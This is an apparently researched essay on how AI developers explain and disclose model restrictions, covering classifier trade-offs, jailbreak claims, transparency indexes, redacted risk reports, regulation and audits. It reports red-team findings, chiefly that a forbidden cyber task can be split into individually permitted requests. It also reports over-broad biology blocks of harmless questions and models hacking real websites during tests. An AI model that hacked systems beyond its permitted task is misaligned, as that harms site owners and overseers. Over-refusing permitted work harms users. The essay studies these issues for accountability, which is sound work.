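An invented example shows what readers could learn from the missing figure. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. The developer can run its classifier with a wide or narrow safety margin, or train a more accurate classifier.

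| Invented case | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Share of all requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 40,000 | 99 | 1 | 4.01% |
| Narrow margin | 6,000 | 80 | 20 | 0.61% |
| More accurate classifier | 6,000 | 99 | 1 | 0.61% |

Narrowing the margin lets through 34,000 more harmless requests and 19 more dangerous ones, or about one dangerous request for every 1,800 harmless ones. That might be a good trade if the dangerous requests involve minor software flaws but a terrible one if they involve a pandemic virus.

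The more accurate classifier gives the developer the same benefit without the extra misses, but in both cases the developer could truthfully announce that blocks had fallen by 85%. The totals, 6,080 and 6,099, differ by only 19 in a million requests because dangerous requests are so rare here that missing a fifth of them barely changes the fallback rate.

Anthropic's launch figure, that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, has the same problem. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, it includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on the disruption users could have faced, not a false-positive rate. It also doesn't measure misses.

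To distinguish the narrow margin from the better classifier, a developer needs a set of requests it already knows to be dangerous. Out of 500 such requests, the better classifier would miss about 5 and the narrow margin about 100. The developer could publish those numbers without revealing any of the requests.

### Fable 5.1 permits what Fable 5 blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users can now have the model find vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. According to the system card, this permission covers only source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source.

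This line is much easier for a classifier to apply than July's rule about what other models can find. It also now allows much of the behaviour that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. When the security firm Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with an automated system, the model identified known flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic noted that its policy permits both.

Capability tests in the same card support the new policy. In a search for flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which Anthropic already allowed to search source code, did so in 79.4%. Allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws therefore gives attackers little they couldn't get from Opus 5. The models differed much more in turning flaws into attacks, which is a good reason to keep blocking exploits. Mythos 5.1 took control of a program's execution on 17 targets,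 while Opus 5 did so in only 4 trials.

Anthropic describes the benefit to users in two ways that aren't equivalent. Near the top of the launch post, it writes that the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". Later, it says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because finding vulnerabilities is now allowed. An intervention may be correct, and blocking a request in July wasn't necessarily a false positive just because the policy allowed it in September. The drop therefore combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more lenient policy, and Anthropic doesn't separate them.

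The description of the biology figure also changed. In August, 85% was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic described it as the drop in fallbacks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. These are different measurements, though both could be roughly true if such questions made up nearly all the fallbacks.

Unlike in August, though, Anthropic published evidence about harmful requests that the classifiers miss. The classifiers scored almost perfectly on a set of harmful cyber requests. An automated attacker, allowed up to 400 model calls per session, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Together with the lower block rates, these results are good evidence that Anthropic didn't simply accept more misses in return for fewer complaints. The attacker result is more informative, because a near-perfect score on one set of requests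 doesn't show how the classifiers would handle harder ones.

Human testers found a different weakness: a forbidden task can be divided into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks, ten of which used this method. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and it expects that such models could do as well alone. If that's right, Fable 5.1 added little, but Anthropic reports no test in which the weaker model worked alone.

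The looser policy also affects how readers should interpret claims about jailbreaks, because fewer outputs count as failures when a developer permits more. Anthropic's headline claim also changed, from no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in June to no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in September. The September claim would still be true if someone found a jailbreak rated one level lower.

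### Fable 5.2 and misuse that got through

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and the company said its safeguards were as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). As the invented example shows, a fall of that size could come from a better classifier or from a narrower margin. The claim that the safeguards are as strong rules out the narrower margin, so it needs to be supported by a miss rate as precise as the 55% figure.

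Anthropic has shown that it can report a safeguard's false-positive rate as well as its detection rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

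These rates depend on the stronger classifier being right, so they leave out anything that both systems missed. A 1% false-positive rate would also be a problem in a system that blocks requests, because it would affect about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. It matters less for a monitor that ranks conversations for human review.

Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The announcements about fallbacks lack this kind of information about real users who got past some of the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say there how many cases it found or whether they involved Fable 5. Monthly counts by type of harm would show whether misuse rose after the rules were loosened in August and September.

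### OpenAI's corrections and wider access

OpenAI keeps a change log in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The entries include a clarification of the card's claims about alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and a corrected health score. Neither entry concerns the limits on cybersecurity or biology, but anyone who quoted the earlier text can see from the log that it has changed.

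The web page and PDF of OpenAI's GPT-4o card give different safety scores. From a one-line entry in a change log, readers could have learned whether OpenAI had fixed an error or run a new test. Google also removed a promise from its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, a change that was easy to miss without the earlier copy.

A system card's change log can omit the changes that matter most to users, since a developer can widen access without altering the model or its scores. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners because the US government asked it to. According to Sobhan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this process less than "optimal". The company later opened the model to the public. Because no test result had set the original limit, readers can't tell from the wider release whether the risk had fallen or officials had just finished their review.

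The same applies to Daybreak Blue, where Astra gives vetted members far more help with exploits than it gives the public. As OpenAI admits more members, more people get that help, even though Astra's scores stay the same. To judge whether the wider access is safe, readers would need to know how many people OpenAI has approved and how many accounts it has closed for misuse.

### What the dates make it possible to check

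On June 9, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would be able to use its model without the biology safeguards "in the coming weeks". On August 7 it was still promising to create such access, and by September 1 it had enrolled the first participants. Biologists therefore had to work around the safeguards, which Anthropic knew were too broad, for longer than its launch post had led them to expect.

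Dates also help readers judge an explanation by showing the order of events. Anthropic published its detailed cyber categories after the dispute over Amazon's report, so they aren't independent evidence that the jailbreak was minor. The rule for Fable 5.1 came even later, and a reader who saw only that rule might wonder why anyone had objected to Fable 5 finding flaws in June.

Anthropic described these changes across several posts and a system card. Its launch post has a notice that the model is available again and a dated note crediting Dyno Therapeutics for the virus data, but the body still describes the restrictions as they stood in June. Someone who reads only that post would conclude that Fable 5 sends most biology questions to Opus 4.8.

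## Studies that score what the documents disclose

Some researchers score many documents against the same checklist, which makes it easier to spot gaps and compare companies. This is quicker than tracing individual decisions, since working out why Anthropic changed a single rule can mean reading several posts, a system card and a few press reports.

These scores mostly measure whether a developer has disclosed a piece of information, not whether anyone else has verified it. For example, the web page and PDF versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o card give conflicting safety scores, but both would get full credit on a checklist that only requires a card to report a safety score.

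### What STREAM asks of a biology test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A report scores zero, half a point or one point on each of the standard's 28 criteria. Some criteria are only for certain kinds of test, so about 20 apply to a multiple-choice test.

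Suppose a developer blocks most questions about virology because its model did well on a virology test. To meet the standard, it would have to report:

- who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might make, and which ability the test measures
- how many questions the test contained, how it was graded, and at least one example
- which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them
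- the model's typical or best score, with a margin of error
- how human experts did on the same test, or why that comparison wasn't possible
- what the developer concluded, and how this affected decisions such as the choice of safeguards

The developer would also have to state in advance which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, or admit that it chose those scores afterwards. This matters because a test can be much easier than the real task. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on multiple-choice laboratory questions is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

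Details about scoring can be just as useful. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's score on its test of hands-on laboratory knowledge both with and without refusals, so readers know that the model passed only with them.

The standard also covers what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered this beforehand. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons between April and June 2026. If it had registered its criteria, readers could have checked the results for Mythos 5 against the earlier version, though Anthropic could still have reworded the threshold.

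Only one of the criteria covers what the developer did in response to its tests. A report on a multiple-choice test could leave out the restriction and lose just one point out of about 20. The standard is also limited to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming, which was the main evidence behind Google's safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

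*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so a developer wanting a template would have had to combine all three.

### Counting what the cards contain

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, covered many more documents in less depth. They took 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and marked 11 categories in each card as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered technical matters such as the model's architecture and computing requirements.

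Most of the figures for safety-critical categories in the study's text are above 50%, although a chart caption describes these categories as often falling below that level. About 65% of cards covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias or unsuitable uses. Only interpretability, meaning how a model works internally, was far lower, at about 20%. The study's point about depth is better supported, since many cards mentioned safety without describing it in detail.

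Mamirov and colleagues then automatically scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, software searched the web, and three language models rated how complete the results were, with the score decided by majority vote. The whole process cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it whenever a company releases a new model. But all three language models received the same search results, so the vote couldn't correct for a document the search missed.

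Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI each scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points on the topic of deceptive behaviour by models, which was worth 4 points for each of the 50 models. They lost 148 of the 200 points available.

The scoring gives little weight to the information that would explain a restriction. Red-team results and refusals are worth one point each out of 100, and risk mitigations are worth four, so a company could publish nothing on any of these and still score 94%. By comparison, the description of the training data is worth seven points.

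Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but only 21.2% had a use policy. This gap matters because a use policy is one of the few restrictions a developer can still place on a model once people have downloaded it. Chae and colleagues also found that many safety sections relied on broad warnings such as "may generate harmful content", so a count of safety sections would include many that describe no test or failure.

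### Two indexes, and a missing company

Two larger projects grade companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to a model's effects on society. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of that fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers changed many indicators and added new companies. The individual scores in the table below come from AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*.

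Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish safety test results but often leave out how they ran the tests, or give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. OpenAI raised the concern that such overlap may have affected Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected the evidence up to June 3, 2026, so the grades predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

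| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | 46 | 35 | 41 | Not covered |
| Safety index, 2026: overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | Not covered |
| Safety index, 2026: risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | Not covered |

The institute's summary table gives OpenAI a C overall, but its text gives a C+. The C fits the scoring better, because a C+ requires a score of at least 2.3.

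Microsoft is missing from both indexes. The institute chose companies mainly for building the most capable models, which tends to exclude companies that sell other developers' models. Mamirov and colleagues gave Microsoft 80%, but they scored documentation of models, so a customer would learn little from that figure about why Copilot refused a request.

xAI's results show how much a score depends on the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues, who gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, put the company at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest in their index. Their index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and companies disclose little about these. Neither score is a good guide to how well xAI explains its restrictions.

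### The indicator on dangerous abilities

For one of the safety index's 37 indicators, the Future of Life Institute recorded which dangerous-capability tests each company ran on its main model, how it ran them, what it concluded, and why. Anthropic and OpenAI had released the same versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that they put through the final round of tests. Google had modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests, but described the changes. These details help readers judge whether a finding applies to the product.

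The experts graded risk assessment as a whole and chose their own weights, so the indicator has no grade of its own. The three companies that received a C+ could differ greatly in how well they tested for dangerous abilities.

Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report for details of its tests. The institute combined the two documents, but a reviewer using STREAM would count only what appears in the card itself, so Google would get less credit for the same disclosure. STREAM's stricter rule is closer to the experience of a customer who opens one document and expects to find the answer there.

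In an earlier version of the indicator, from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute also counted pages on severe risks, listing 36 in the card for Claude 4, 16 in OpenAI's card for o3 and 8 in Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length is a poor measure of explanation, since Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden limit in one paragraph of a 319-page card. In that summer's full report, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute more usefully asked Anthropic to explain in its cards how each test relates to a specific risk.

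In 2026 the experts criticised the safety frameworks of all the leading companies because their thresholds are rarely numerical. This leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards.

### How developers take part

Companies can respond to both projects. In the first edition of the transparency index, they could contest their scores before publication. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google and OpenAI submitted reports on their own practices for the 2025 edition, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's. Companies that prepared their own reports generally scored higher, though Anthropic outscored both Google and OpenAI. A score can therefore reflect how much effort a company put into participating, as well as what it had already made public.

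Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the safety index's survey. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after "some period of broad internal use". Restrictions based on the completed tests could protect customers but came too late for that earlier internal use.

### Has anyone else reported the result?

The safety index relies mainly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it must assume their official reports are truthful. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

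One basic check is whether a second organisation got the same result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

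Two testers might get different scores on the same test because they worded the questions differently or one gave the model more time, so a difference doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. But 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test, so it's often impossible to find out why the scores differ. When Reuel and colleagues compared results from developers and outsiders for the same tests, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

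The study covers benchmarks of all kinds, and its main findings don't rank developers. The problem is probably worse for the tests behind restrictions, because many of them are private. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test in which Astra attacked targets modelled on the company's own systems. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer share sensitive details privately with an independent party, such as a government institute, which would then vouch for them in the report. Proposals for outside auditors go further than this modest form of verification.

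### Full marks for an unexplained line

OpenAI's limit on exploits is an example of a restriction that could score well without being fully explained. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. The table applies questions like those in these studies to what OpenAI published about Astra.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed |
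|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help |
| How large were the tests? | 41 known flaws in ExploitBench, and 20 newer ones |
| Which version did OpenAI test on the newer flaws? | The one available to vetted defenders |
| Did outsiders test the model? | Yes: Irregular set it 226 challenges |
| What difference does the restriction make? | Astra completes 92% of proof-of-concept exploits for vetted users and 2.4% for the public |
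| What did OpenAI decide? | To give fuller help only to vetted defenders |

OpenAI would earn and deserve most of the available points because few developers publish this much. But the answers don't explain why the public can't get a proof of concept for a flaw that the software's makers fixed years ago.

The disclosure score can't show whether OpenAI restricted the right requests, because OpenAI could have restricted more or less and received the same score. If it had allowed those requests, it could have published the same tests with a figure higher than 2.4%, and its score would not have changed. The score would also have been the same if OpenAI had blocked all help with finding flaws.

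The STREAM paper has the same gap. Its model answer on how test results should affect decisions describes an invented system in a medium-risk category, which requires "enhanced monitoring, usage restrictions, and additional content filtering". The answer connects the tests to a risk level and that level to safeguards, but it doesn't describe the usage restrictions or explain why milder ones wouldn't have been enough.

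### Following a finding into the product

None of these studies traces red-team findings to limits on a product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer. It examines whether developers published test results from both before and after they added safeguards, since readers need both to tell what the safeguards changed. Among models available in early 2025, OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had published only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5.

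Reporting results both with and without safeguards can still mislead. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. This is probably because training a model not to refuse can also make it less capable. Results from the version without safeguards may then understate the danger, and the comparison would understate the safeguards' effect.

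A study of how findings lead to product restrictions would have to start from the restrictions. Researchers could list 50 that users encounter, then look for the finding behind each one, the reason for its exact scope, and a measurement of its effect. They could score the reason as McCaslin and colleagues score their criteria, by asking which milder restriction the developer considered and what evidence ruled it out.

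By that measure, OpenAI's limit on exploits would score zero. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing might earn half a point, because the company only partly explained the number. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 would score higher, because the company gave a reason for treating source code differently from compiled programs and published test results that support it.

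## Unpublished safeguards reports and who may read them

OpenAI's limit on exploits scores zero for its reasons because the score counts only reasons the company has published. The reasons may well exist in an internal document. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The full report contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information attackers could use.

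The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, drew on the internal report for its recommendation, as did OpenAI's leaders when they decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Readers of the card learn the decision, but not the group's arguments for it, whether any member disagreed, or whether anyone proposed a milder rule for exploits.

### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI published outlines of its worst cases for cyberattacks: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of power plants or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For biological and chemical weapons, it wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to test its safeguards. It showed those scenarios only to selected third parties, because the details might help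 someone plan an attack.

When OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, it can switch Astra to stricter rules, under which the model refuses most of the cybersecurity help that could serve either attackers or defenders. Two customers who send the same question may therefore get different answers. OpenAI lists some of the behaviour that counts against an account, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, but does not disclose how much of it triggers the stricter rules.

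### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from its system cards and with some passages removed. The August 14, 2026 report covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and misaligned models. Cyberattacks aren't among its main subjects, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so Anthropic's report is a poor source for the reasons behind Claude Fable 5's limits on exploits.

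It is a much better source on biology, because Anthropic disclosed a failure that readers of its system cards could not have discovered. Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

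Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read all 62 remaining conversations, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The red-teaming conversations are the weak point in this check. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have provided the access. The attacker's conversations would have looked like ordinary red teaming. If staff drew their sample of 30 from the 378 conversations and found no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been real misuse, at 95% confidence. Readers can calculate this only because Anthropic published the numbers. Anthropic gives other reasons to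 think the gap did little harm, including that most conversations were short.

Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk in February as low.

### What Anthropic removes, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four grounds for removing text from a risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list isn't exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

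Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted" in the contents list of its February report, so readers know that the appendix exists but not its subject.

Anthropic cut passages from an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. It said some would have increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". To make the second judgment, Anthropic had to weigh the public's interest against its own.

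The best-documented omission from the August report is an incident that Anthropic removed in full. Before publishing, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but said the missing incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. It thought Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair.

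A 24-minute review of Claude models by a Claude model cannot replace an outside review. It is still good evidence that the cut mattered, because Anthropic had strong reason to dispute the point and didn't.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which seems to be more powerful than its Mythos models and which it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built it for specialised internal work, or may consider it too dangerous to release or too useful to rivals. If danger is the reason, a finding about Model 2 has led to the strictest possible restriction, and the public doesn't know what the finding was.

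### Which secrets help attackers?

The case for secrecy is strongest for facts that an attacker could use directly, such as the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into. OpenAI told their makers about the flaws promptly, so the secrecy could be temporary. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

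OpenAI also has good reason to hide the exact point at which it tightens the rules for an account. If attackers knew that the fifth suspicious request triggered a review, they would stop after four and open a new account. But OpenAI could publish how many accounts it has moved to the stricter rules, and how many owners successfully appealed, without helping anyone evade those rules.

In the three weapons scenarios, naming the pathogen and the step where an attacker would most need help could amount to a plan. The type of attacker is much less sensitive, and OpenAI already names several types it considers, from lone individuals to state programmes. OpenAI could reveal which of these types appear in the scenarios. Biologists could then judge whether the safeguards that block some of their questions are aimed at experts or at amateurs who need help with basic laboratory work.

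Other omissions are harder to defend on safety grounds. One of OpenAI's new biology tests asks a model to predict how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60 for its Critical level after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI gives the number of experts but not the range of their answers, although publishing those 14 numbers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Astra's result would be reassuring if all 14 had suggested a threshold between 0.55 and 0.65, but if four had suggested 0.35, Astra would have exceeded the threshold proposed by nearly a third of the experts.

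Publishing sample sizes is equally harmless. In an outside review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons depended mostly on exercises with human experts. It wrote that these "may involve fewer than ten experts", with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A careful reviewer should be able to state the number of experts exactly.

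Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had similar trouble after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three such incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully explained which models, kinds of test and period the runs covered. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but if only 1,000 of those runs gave the model any reason to attack a website, the relevant rate would be one in 333.

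Decision criteria, such as OpenAI's unpublished cut-off for a severe jailbreak, fall in between. The cut-off is how much of its ability a jailbroken model must retain for OpenAI to call the jailbreak severe, and knowing it wouldn't help anyone find a jailbreak. Paid testers already know the criteria, so publishing them wouldn't add to any reasonable worry a company might have that testers will aim just above the cut-off.

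Dissent is the most awkward thing to publish. Claude's review revealed that the decision to raise the August risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Nobody could misuse that fact, and readers can learn from it that the rating was a close call. Companies can fairly object that staff will be less frank if they expect to see their arguments in print. Anthropic avoided this problem by naming no one. OpenAI could likewise state whether its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation was unanimous and summarise the main objection without naming anyone.

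### Employees, trustees and reviewers

Anthropic gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It argues that these people can raise concerns if the public version is misleading. It also bars itself from using non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures guard against outright dishonesty, but less well against assumptions that employees share. Anyone who read the full February report could have noticed that it omitted the contractor platforms, yet Anthropic still published it.

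An outsider is more likely to question such assumptions. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had seen: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text and said it would publish a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions.

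Anthropic's current policy sets good terms for such reviews. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

Anthropic must hold a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that outsiders can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic doesn't think it has reached either threshold. It can therefore restrict a model because of a serious biological finding and redact that finding without having to show it to a reviewer.

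The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could close this gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of any risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The trust didn't request one for the August report.

### What regulators receive

Companies can't choose their regulators the way they choose their reviewers. The European Union's rules give officials the most information. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company sends a model report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies that don't sign have to show that they comply with it in some other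 way.

In the model report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It explains how it decided to go ahead, describes its safeguards and their limitations, and attaches reports from outside evaluators. It also supplies at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random so that the company can't pick flattering ones.

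The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. Officials must protect trade secrets, so they may learn the reason for a restriction but be unable to publish it.

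California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The public can't obtain those summaries through records requests.

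A developer may remove text from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal, and keep the original text for five years. Replacing a title with "Appendix redacted" would barely meet that standard unless the developer explained the removal elsewhere. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

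New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

| Rules | Who receives what | What the developer may remove | Must it explain a particular restriction? |
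|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office gets the full model report; the public may get a summary | From the full report, only what national security law requires | Partly: it must justify the remaining risk and describe its safeguards |
| California SB 53 | The public gets a transparency report; the state gets summaries of internal risks | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with a description of the cut | No: it must list general restrictions |
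| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The public gets similar documents; the state gets incident reports | Much the same as in California | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to explain why a milder restriction wouldn't have worked. California's lawmakers wanted users to know what the limits are. The EU is mainly concerned with whether the remaining risk is low enough, so a company can meet its requirement by imposing a restriction far broader than necessary. OpenAI could tell the AI Office that blocking nearly all public help with exploits makes the risk from Astra acceptable, without having to show that allowing exploits for old, published flaws would make it unacceptable.

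### What an auditor could confirm

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors fill the gap between confidential reports and public summaries, as accountants do for company finances. An auditor would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal's four levels of assurance differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust.

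At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4, which aren't yet feasible, would require the auditor to assume even less.

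Depending on its level and scope, an audit can include access to the model's internals and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

For OpenAI's limit on exploits, an auditor with level 1 access could probably read the internal Safeguards Report and confirm that the public summary matches it. The auditor could also learn how many jailbreaks fell below OpenAI's severity cut-off and whether the fixes for the new ones worked. With level 2 access to minutes and staff, the auditor could find out whether the Safety Advisory Group had considered a milder rule and, if so, why the group rejected it. The auditor would need level 4 access to be sure that OpenAI hadn't hidden an inconvenient test result.

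Level 2 would also have given an auditor a better chance of finding Anthropic's contractor gap. Outside safeguard testers attack the public product, and they would have found the biological classifiers working normally because the failure was in a part of the company that customers never see.

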